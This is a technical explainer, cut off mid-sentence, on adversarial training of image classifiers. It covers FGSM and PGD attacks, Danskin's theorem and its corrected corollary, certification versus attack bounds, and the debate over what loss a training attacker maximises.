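# Adversarial training: how strong are the attacks it trains on, and what is guaranteed about them?

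## Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show. In 2013 researchers reported that they could make an accurate neural network mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet recognises a panda but labels the same picture a gibbon, with high confidence, once a faint pattern of noise is added. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds the alteration is called an attack.

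At each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the current training images to make the network misclassify them, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The network learns nothing directly from harmful changes that the attack misses. The attack's thoroughness therefore matters a great deal, and researchers disagree about how thorough it has to be.

### The budget and the objective

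An attacker without limits could swap the panda for a picture of a gibbon, which would prove nothing. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Most work on images uses the $L_\infty$ norm, or max norm, which measures a change to an image by the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value at once by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The permitted inputs form a box around the original. The $L_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, so the inputs it permits form a ball. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concedes that neither norm matches human perception but defends both because they make the attacker's power explicit.

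Robust error is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget causes a wrong label. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. A single harmful change is enough to count the input as a failure, even if every other change within the budget is harmless. Robust error can never be lower than ordinary error, because making no change is also within the budget.

Gradient-based training cannot use this count directly. An input is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to the network's weights usually doesn't change the count, and there is no way to tell which direction to adjust them. Training instead uses a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches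 zero.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put these pieces into the form that most later work adopts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $L$ for the surrogate loss; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change. The online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the order matters because the maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the weights the defender has chosen.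 If the loss at the true maximum for an input is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network on that input. This guarantee holds only when the loss is measured at the true maximum.

### One training step

The tutorial gives the procedure as a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 100 of them.
2. For each image, run an attack against the network as it currently stands and keep the change $\delta$ that the attack returns.
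3. Compute the loss on the altered images, under the true labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, then start again with a new batch.

Step 2 is the training attack, and two algorithms dominate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

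$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x L$ denotes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, it gives whether raising that value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, as plus or minus one. FGSM therefore moves every pixel value by the full budget, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss according to the gradient.

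Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside, which in the $L_\infty$ case means clipping each pixel value to the edge of the box. The method increases the loss; "descent" refers to the negative loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, from a random starting point in the box. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

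Training on FGSM examples takes little extra compute and makes a network much better at resisting FGSM. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% on FGSM examples for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on a mix of clean and FGSM images. Random noise of the same size was almost useless as a substitute. Networks trained on it still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. The benefit comes from searching for a harmful change to the image, whereas random noise points in no particular direction, so its effects on the output mostly cancel.

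Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, is the justification for following the gradient at the attacked image. Under the theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the ordinary gradient taken at the point where the maximum occurs. This assumes that the attack has found the exact maximum, which no training attack on a deep network guarantees. The theorem also assumes a smoothness that common networks lack. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and point to the steady fall of the loss during their training runs. The tutorial reports that, in practice, the better the attack solves the inner problem, the better robust training works.

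### A case with an exact answer

The worst attack on a linear classifier can be found without a search. For example, a classifier with two input values and weights $(2, -1)$ might predict the positive class when its score is positive. The input $(0.5, 0.4)$ belongs to the positive class and has a score of $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, so the classifier labels it correctly.

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ wants to push the score down. The best move lowers the first value by $\epsilon$, which costs the score $2\epsilon$, and raises the second by $\epsilon$, which costs it another $\epsilon$. No other permitted change does more damage, so the worst score is exactly

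$$0.6 - \epsilon\,(|2| + |-1|) = 0.6 - 3\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst input is $(0.4, 0.5)$ and its score is 0.3, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same under every change of up to that size. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the worst input is $(0.25, 0.65)$ and its score is $-0.15$, so the label flips. The worst-case score reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.2$. FGSM reaches the worst input in one step. For $\epsilon = 0.25$, PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the same input on its third step, after the projection removes the overshoot.

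Images are so vulnerable because the effect of the attack grows with the sum of the absolute weights, their $L_1$ norm. Each pixel adds little to this sum, but an image has thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by the exact worst-case change with a budget of 0.25.

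The inner optimisation problem can also be solved exactly for other models. *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* derives closed formulas, or optimisation problems that a computer can solve easily, for tasks such as regression and matrix completion.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many deep networks consist of linear layers with simple switches between them. The most common switch is the ReLU, a unit that passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as every unit stays on or stays off, the whole network is linear and the formula above applies. But the box around an image usually contains many linear pieces, each with a different combination of on and off units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, examined a PGD-trained digit classifier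 with 4,804 ReLUs. For an average image and a budget of 0.1, they could not rule out a change of state for about 546 of them. That allows up to $2^{546}$ combinations of on and off states, though many will never occur.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces of the network, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. These measurements contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' conjecture that networks behave almost linearly near a given image, which would make FGSM nearly exact.

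Exact search is still possible. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided ReLU a yes-or-no variable and pass the problem to a solver, which returns either a harmful change or a proof that none exists. For a small network of 400 ReLUs, this took 3.69 seconds per image on eight processors. At that rate, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about two and a half days, and training needs many passes.

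Complexity theory suggests that no efficient general method exists for deciding whether a classifier has a harmful change. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, and nobody has an efficient general method for any NP-complete problem. Approximation can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows for the $L_1$ norm that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to come within a certain factor of the smallest harmful change, and the factor grows with the number of units. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows under a standard assumption that exact checking stays hard in the worst case even after random noise is added to every weight, so the hard cases do not depend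 on finely tuned weights.

These results all concern the worst network that someone could construct. Soltanalian says that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. We need experiments to find out how well a gradient search does on the networks people actually train.

### Three meanings of a "strong" attack

Papers on adversarial training call an attack strong in at least three senses: it raises the loss, it comes near the highest loss anywhere in the allowed region, or it flips the label whenever a perturbation within the budget can flip it.

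In the linear example, all three coincide. Lowering the score raises the loss, the lowest score gives the highest loss, and if the lowest score is still positive, no allowed perturbation can flip the label. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack does not change the label, even though it is as strong as possible.

With three or more classes, the point with the highest loss may still be classified correctly. Suppose one point in the box gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The label is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point, the true class has 0.45 and one wrong class has 0.55, so the label is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. If these two points have the highest losses in the box, an attack that maximises the loss perfectly will choose the first, which is classified correctly. A misclassified point always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69,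 because its true class has a probability of at most one half, but a loss above 0.69 does not guarantee misclassification. The margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, is negative exactly when the input is misclassified.

Conversely, an attack that flips the label may still be far below the highest loss in the box, for example if it stops just past the decision boundary. Robust error depends only on whether the label flips, whereas Danskin's theorem requires the highest loss. An attack can therefore be strong enough to measure a network's robust error but too weak to train the network, or the other way round.

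### What attacks prove, and what certificates prove

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on a given input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since the search may have missed a permitted change that causes a wrong label. The robust error found by an attack is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and the estimate depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, unchanged between tests, had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

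Tests have overstated the robustness of defences before. Wiyatno and colleagues report that new attacks broke several defences shortly after a leading machine-learning conference accepted them in 2018. These defences had relied on gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though harmful changes exist. Researchers now commonly report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. This makes scores comparable, but AutoAttack is still a search and can miss harmful changes.

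A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label the network gives a particular input. The lack of a certificate does not prove that an input is unsafe, just as a failed attack does not prove that it is safe. Most certification methods analyze a simplified region that contains every output the network could produce and some it could not, so they may fail to certify a safe input. Attacks give a lower bound on the true robust error and certificates give an upper bound, while exact search finds the true value.

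Tjeng and colleagues closed it for four digit classifiers of one design, each trained for its own budget:

| $L_\infty$ budget | Robust error found by PGD | True robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed few failures at the smallest budget and about a fifth of them at the largest. These networks came from a certified training method, so the gap may differ after adversarial training. For a small PGD-trained network at a budget of 0.1, the figures were 9.03% and 9.74%.

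Attacks look stronger in Marro and Lombardi's measurements. They ran seven simple attacks on each image, kept the closest harmful change that any of them found, and compared its distance with the true minimum from an exact solver. The attacks overestimated the minimum by only 2% to 5% on average. The networks were small, with at most about 80,000 parameters, and the comparison excludes images for which the solver could not establish the optimum. The two results are compatible. If the nearest harmful change is at a distance of 0.098 and an attack finds one at 0.102, the attack overestimates the distance by only about 4%, but it still misses the harmful change within a budget of 0.1. Consistent with this, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's misses cluster where the nearest harmful change is close to the budget limit.

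Certificates also have a loophole, because they prove properties of the network as the verifier models it, which may differ from the network as it runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a doctored digit classifier that labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Leading verifiers did not cover all the settings in which such networks might run.

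### Four answers

Researchers disagree about how strong the training attack must be. Mądry and colleagues argue that gradient search suffices. They grant that isolated points of much higher loss may exist, but conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will find them. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argue that the problem is what the attack maximises. Raising a surrogate loss need not produce errors, so the attacker needs a separate loss. Others would start with weak attacks and strengthen them as the network improves. Certified training replaces the search for attacks with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which it tries to lower. An attack gives only a lower bound, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, and lowering that bound can leave the true worst-case loss high.

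## The view that gradient search finds strong enough attacks

The loss around an image can have many separate peaks, and which one a gradient method climbs depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues argue that this matters little for the networks people train in practice, because the peaks that PGD reaches are nearly equal in height. Any of them can therefore serve as a training attack. Their experiments are convincing evidence about the peaks PGD finds, but weaker evidence about any it misses. They also argue theoretically that training on the worst input lowers the worst-case loss, but the argument contains an error, which other researchers corrected in 2023.

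### The restart experiments

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image, each time from a new random point in the $L_\infty$ box, using ordinary and adversarially trained networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they tracked the loss over 20 runs per image. The loss rose in much the same way in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

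They then took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses again clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, and were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

The runs found different peaks, typically about as far apart as two random points in the box. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

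This is strong evidence about PGD, at least on those ten images. If even one start in 30,000 led to a much higher peak, 100,000 starts would have found such a peak with a probability of about 96%. It is weaker evidence about whether the box contains higher peaks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region that spans 90% of the box's width in every pixel fills only about $10^{-36}$ of its volume, and random starts will almost certainly miss it. The gradient may still lead a run into the region from outside, but the experiment cannot show that it always would.

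Attack runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they make the network misclassify the image. The MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% against a single 40-step run of PGD, and 90.4% against 20 such runs per image, where one success is enough. So for nearly 3% of the test images, a single run failed but another run from a different start succeeded.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason to doubt that the loss levels off so early. They ran two of AutoAttack's searches well past the default step limit, on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. The searches mostly reached their best values after that limit, and the best stopping point varied from image to image. These counts show when the best value appeared but not how much it improved on earlier ones, so the late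 gains may be small.

### From PGD to every gradient-based attack

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture is about first-order attackers, which use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. If no such attacker can find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack with the same budget.

They compare this to cryptography, which offers security only against attackers with limited computing power. First-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning, so in their view a defence against first-order attackers covers the attacks in use at the time. The conjecture does not apply to the exact solvers that Tjeng and colleagues used, which do not depend on gradients.

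They tested their two main networks with several attacks. In the last row of the table, the attacker cannot see the network's weights and prepares the images on an independently trained copy.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
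| PGD on a loss devised by Carlini and Wagner | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These results are from 2017, and later networks do better on CIFAR-10. They were a large advance at the time, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly but only 3.5% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues still called their CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory".

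They also publicly challenged others to break their networks. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* reports reducing the accuracy of the secret challenge networks to 88.56% on MNIST and 44.71% on CIFAR-10, only about one percentage point below the lowest figures in the table. A new attack designed to beat PGD gained little on these networks, as the conjecture predicts.

The MNIST result needs some caution because part of the network's resistance could come from gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three just scaled the pixel values, subtracted a threshold and applied a ReLU. A pixel below all three thresholds has a gradient of zero, so PGD gets no signal from it, even where a permitted change would lift the pixel over a threshold. Random starts reduce this problem by pushing some of these pixels over a threshold by chance.

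The word "all" in the conjecture also covers only attacks with one kind of budget. Liang and colleagues tested two ImageNet-100 networks, one trained on $L_2$ attacks and the other on attacks that used a measure of perceptual similarity. Both had a robust accuracy of 0% under an attack with an $L_1$ budget, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes. The researchers attribute this to differences in how attacks distribute their changes, which can be spread over many pixels or concentrated on a few. A network may learn to resist only the patterns it was trained on.

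### Capacity

A strong training attack is of little use if the network is too small to learn from it. In adversarial training, the network has to separate the whole boxes of allowed perturbations around the training points, not just the points themselves as in ordinary training. A straight line between two groups of points may still pass through the corners of their boxes. A boundary that avoids every box may have to bend much more, and Zhao notes that it may also be harder to learn.

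Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training on MNIST. They started with a very small network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and kept doubling its size. Under PGD training with a budget of 0.3, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify clean digits accurately. As the networks grew, their loss on the attacked training images fell.

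"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that making the layers of a standard network ten times wider raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%. Most of the gain was therefore on clean images. The paper recommends combining a large network with the strongest available attack. Its MNIST experiment shows why the network should be large, since a small one may do worse when trained on a strong attack than when trained on none.

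### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

Finding a bad input is only half of a training step. The update to the weights must also lower the worst-case loss, which for one image is

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which $\varphi$ changes when the weights move in a direction $h$:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

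The set $\Delta^*(\theta)$ contains every input change that produces the highest loss. If there is only one such change, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at that change is not zero, then a small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues claim more than this in an appendix. According to their corollary, moving against the gradient at any one of the worst inputs lowers the worst-case loss, even if several inputs tie. In the proof, they take $h$ to be the gradient at the chosen input and show that $\varphi'(\theta; h)$ is at least $\|h\|^2$, which is positive. Moving along the gradient therefore raises the worst-case loss, and they conclude that moving against it lowers the loss.

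That conclusion holds for smooth functions, but the maximum of several functions can have a kink, where it may rise in both directions. The lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) give the simplest case. The largest value of $x\delta$ for $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1 is $|x|$. At $x = 0$, every $\delta$ gives the same value. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, but a step in the opposite direction increases $|x|$.

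### When several inputs tie for worst

No step could have helped in that example, because $|x|$ is already at its minimum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proves with a counterexample that the corollary is false. A gradient descent step computed at an optimal attack can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

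This can happen even when a better step exists, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two changes to an image produce the losses $3a+b$ and $-a+b$, measured relative to their starting value. The losses tie at $a=b=0$. If the attack returns the first change, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, and a step of 0.1 against it leads to $a=-0.3$ and $b=-0.1$. The first loss falls by 1.0, but the second rises by 0.2, so the maximum also rises by 0.2. A smaller step would still raise the maximum, but by less.

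Training on the other change fails too. The gradient of its loss is $(-1, 1)$, so the same step leads to $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.1$, and the first loss rises by 0.2. Lowering $b$ alone by 0.1 would reduce both losses by 0.1, but training on either attack alone does not find this direction.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method for finding it, called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness (2024)* sets out the procedure. DDi collects several attacks, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for each, and looks for the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length:

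$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\ \|\alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_M g_M\|^2, \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

The weights then move against that average. In the example, the best mix is one quarter of $(3, 1)$ and three quarters of $(-1, 1)$. The horizontal parts cancel and leave $(0, 1)$, so the update lowers only $b$. In general, unless the shortest average is zero, a small step against it reduces the loss on every attack in the mix. DDi does not guarantee this for attacks its search missed, and running several attacks per image takes more compute than running one.

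The gains in practice were limited. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, and was more stable, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch. Ordinary PGD training still did better in networks that combined batch normalisation with ReLUs. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

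### When the attack stops too early

DDi addresses the case where the attack has found a worst input but ignores others that tie with it. Liang and colleagues consider an attack that has not found a worst input at all. Their network has one weight, $\theta$, one ReLU and one training point, with input 0 and target 0. The attacker may move the input to any $x'$ between $-1$ and 1, and the loss is the squared output:

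$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\ \big(\max(\theta x', 0)\big)^2$$

At $\theta=1$, the worst input is $x'=1$, with a loss of 1. The gradient with respect to the weight is 2, so a step of 0.1 reduces $\theta$ to 0.8 and the worst-case loss to 0.64. But at $x'=0$ the gradient with respect to the input is zero, so a gradient attack that reaches this point will stop there. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero, so training on this input leaves both $\theta$ and the worst-case loss at 1.

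Random starts largely solve this problem. PGD gets stuck if it starts at a negative $x'$, where the ReLU is off, and reaches the worst input if it starts at a positive one. Half of all starts succeed, so the chance that ten starts all fail is less than one in a thousand. The restart experiments would also have exposed the problem, because about half of the final losses would have been 0 and the other half 1. A harmful region would be harder to detect if almost no starts led to it, but it would have the same effect on training.

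Mądry and colleagues partly address the case where an attack finds only a local peak. They apply Danskin's theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. If no other point in the region ties with it, the update lowers the worst loss there. This ensures progress against the attack that PGD found, but the loss may still rise elsewhere in the box, as it did after the first update in the example with two weights.

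### Whether ties matter in practice

Near-ties can cause the same trouble as exact ties because real updates have a finite size. If the second loss in the example were $-a+b-0.01$, the first change would be the only worst one and Danskin's theorem would apply in full. Yet a step of 0.1 would raise the maximum by 0.19, and only steps smaller than 0.005 would lower it. The rarity of exact ties is therefore a weaker defence of PGD training than the similar argument Mądry and colleagues make about the kinks that ReLUs cause. They argue that such points have zero volume, so training should never land exactly on one.

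Near-ties between attacks also appear to be common. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* reports that attacks from different starting points end well apart but reach similar losses, far above the loss on the clean image. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern. It supports their claim that one run of PGD is about as good as another, but it also means that many different attacks are nearly tied for the highest loss. Minimisation tends to create such ties because it pushes down the highest loss until it meets the next one.

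A better reply is that an individual update can raise the worst-case loss without stopping training from making progress. The example shows this if training continues with steps of 0.1, always against the gradient of whichever loss is currently higher:

| Update | $a$ | $b$ | $3a+b$ | $-a+b$ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
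| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

After four updates the worst-case loss has fallen by 0.4, the same amount as if every update had lowered $b$ alone. One update followed the first gradient and three followed the second, the same proportions that DDi used. PGD training may benefit from similar averaging, because it attacks each image from a new random starting point every time the image comes up.

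*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves something similar for linear classifiers, where a formula gives the exact worst attack. Ties occur here whenever a weight is zero, because changing the corresponding input value then has no effect on the score. If some linear classifier can label every permitted version of every training point correctly, then with any constant step size the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the widest margin from all those permitted inputs. On some datasets, though, the worst-case loss rises infinitely often during training.

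But progress can be very slow. The distance from the ideal direction shrinks in proportion to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. This ratio is about 0.28 after a thousand updates and still 0.19 after a million. For any number of updates, Feng and Paudice can construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed level after that many updates.

In both of these examples the worst-case loss is convex, so a step that raises the loss can still bring the weights closer to the minimum. Deep networks don't have a convex loss, so the case for using PGD training on them is empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models (2019)* reports that training with inexact attacks seems to give good robustness, at least against the kind of change used in training. Cevher, a co-author of the correction, also says that the lack of descent "does not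 seem to matter" in practice.

The evidence therefore suggests that attacks that miss the worst input are a bigger concern than ties. Training loss can fall steadily even when attacks miss it. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it classified 95.1% of FGSM test images correctly but 0.0% of PGD ones.

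## The view that attacker and defender need different losses

FGSM misses harmful changes because its search is too short. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, by Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and colleagues, describes a fault that a longer search cannot fix. The point with the highest cross-entropy in the box may be harmless even when another point in the box is harmful, as in the earlier three-class example. This fault is real but limited, and the evidence is mixed on whether giving the attacker a separate loss makes networks more robust.

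### Why an upper bound suits only the defender

Count a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0. Cross-entropy is never below this count if the logarithm is in base 2, which turns the minimum loss for a wrong label from 0.69 into 1. A defender who pushes cross-entropy down therefore pushes down a ceiling on the error. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising a ceiling does not lift what is underneath it. If $\delta^*$ is the change that maximises the loss, all that follows is

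$$\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong label at } x+\delta^*] \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The right-hand side can be well above 1 while the left-hand side is 0.

More classes make the mismatch worse. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.11 at one point in the box and splits the rest evenly among the nine wrong classes, at about 0.099 each. The network classifies this point correctly, but the loss is $-\ln 0.11 = 2.21$. The misclassified point from the three-class example, with 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one wrong class, has a loss of only 0.80, so maximizing cross-entropy favors the correctly classified point.

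An appendix to the paper shows that a real classifier can behave like this. It takes two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and gives its three classes the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0, -1)$ belongs to the first class and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at $(0, -0.2)$, where the loss is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the label is still right. A diagonal move to $(0.57, -0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the third class wins, but the loss is only 0.92. Cross-entropy increases as both rivals gain on the true class, but an error needs only one of them to overtake it. The same thing happens at every distance limit from about 0.71, the smallest move that can cause an error, up to 1.

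### How far cross-entropy can mislead

Write $z_j$ for the network's score for class $j$ and $M_j = z_j - z_y$ for the lead of a wrong class $j$ over the true class $y$. Robey and colleagues call $M_j$ the negative margin, and the largest $M_j$ is the margin with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through these leads:

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{S}\big), \qquad S = \log \sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j}$$

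The loss rises whenever $S$ rises, so an attack on cross-entropy is really an attack on $S$. *MMA Training* (2018) calls $S$ the soft logit margin loss, and points out that PGD finds the same change with either loss because it uses only the direction of the gradient. $S$ is a blurred version of the largest lead, and for $K$ classes the blur is limited:

$$\max_{j\ne y} M_j \;\le\; S \;\le\; \max_{j\ne y} M_j + \log(K-1)$$

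Ordinary PGD training thus already attacks a quantity close to the margin. With ten classes, that quantity and the margin differ by at most $\log 9$, or about 2.2. An exact attack on cross-entropy must therefore cause an error if any permitted change makes a rival class more than nine times as probable as the true class. In the ten-class example, the rival was only 1.2 times as probable, so this guarantee did not apply.

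In some cases, the loss value alone also shows whether the label is correct. A loss below $\log 2$, or 0.69, always means a correct label. With $K$ classes, the true class has a probability of at least $1/K$ whenever the label is correct, so a loss above $\log K$ always means a wrong label. This threshold is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The paper's remark that the loss can be "arbitrarily large" without an error is true only if the number of classes also grows.

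With two classes, the thresholds are equal, $S$ equals the only $M_j$, and both objectives have the same maximisers. A different attacker loss, such as Mianjy and Arora's "reflected" cross-entropy, must therefore be justified by how the search behaves.

Robey and colleagues' further claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" about the trained network's robustness is too strong. If the highest cross-entropy in the box is below 0.69, the network labels every point in the box correctly. The mismatch matters for images on which training cannot get the loss that low. Many such images occur in CIFAR-10, where attacks at 8/255 succeed on about half of the test images.

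Cross-entropy has another weakness. When a network is very confident, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient of cross-entropy to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains this problem and proposes a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss.

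### The attacks inside TRADES and MART

Two popular variants of adversarial training choose their attacks differently. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to balance robustness against accuracy on clean images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write its objective as

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x+\delta),\, p(x)\big)$$

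Here $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities, $\beta$ sets the balance, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. The attack searches for the largest change in the network's output without using the true label.

The objection applies to the TRADES attack even with two classes. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.52 on the clean image. One permitted change raises this to 0.95, and another lowers it to 0.48. Only the second causes an error, but its divergence from the clean prediction is only 0.003, compared with 0.46 for the first. Because the attack maximizes this divergence, it would choose the first change, which makes the network more confident in the right answer.

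This weakens TRADES less than it might seem to, because the defender minimizes the divergence itself, whether or not the attack causes errors. If the largest divergence in the box is tiny, the network's output barely changes anywhere in the box, and the first term of the objective trains the network to classify the clean image correctly. The drawback is that some updates go toward suppressing harmless changes in the output.

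MART, a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues, attacks with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy and changes only the defender's loss, which treats correctly classified and misclassified images differently. The objection to standard adversarial training therefore also applies to MART. Using different losses for the attacker and defender doesn't solve the problem unless the attacker's loss tracks errors.

### One attack for each wrong class

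Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the defender and give the attacker the largest negative margin:
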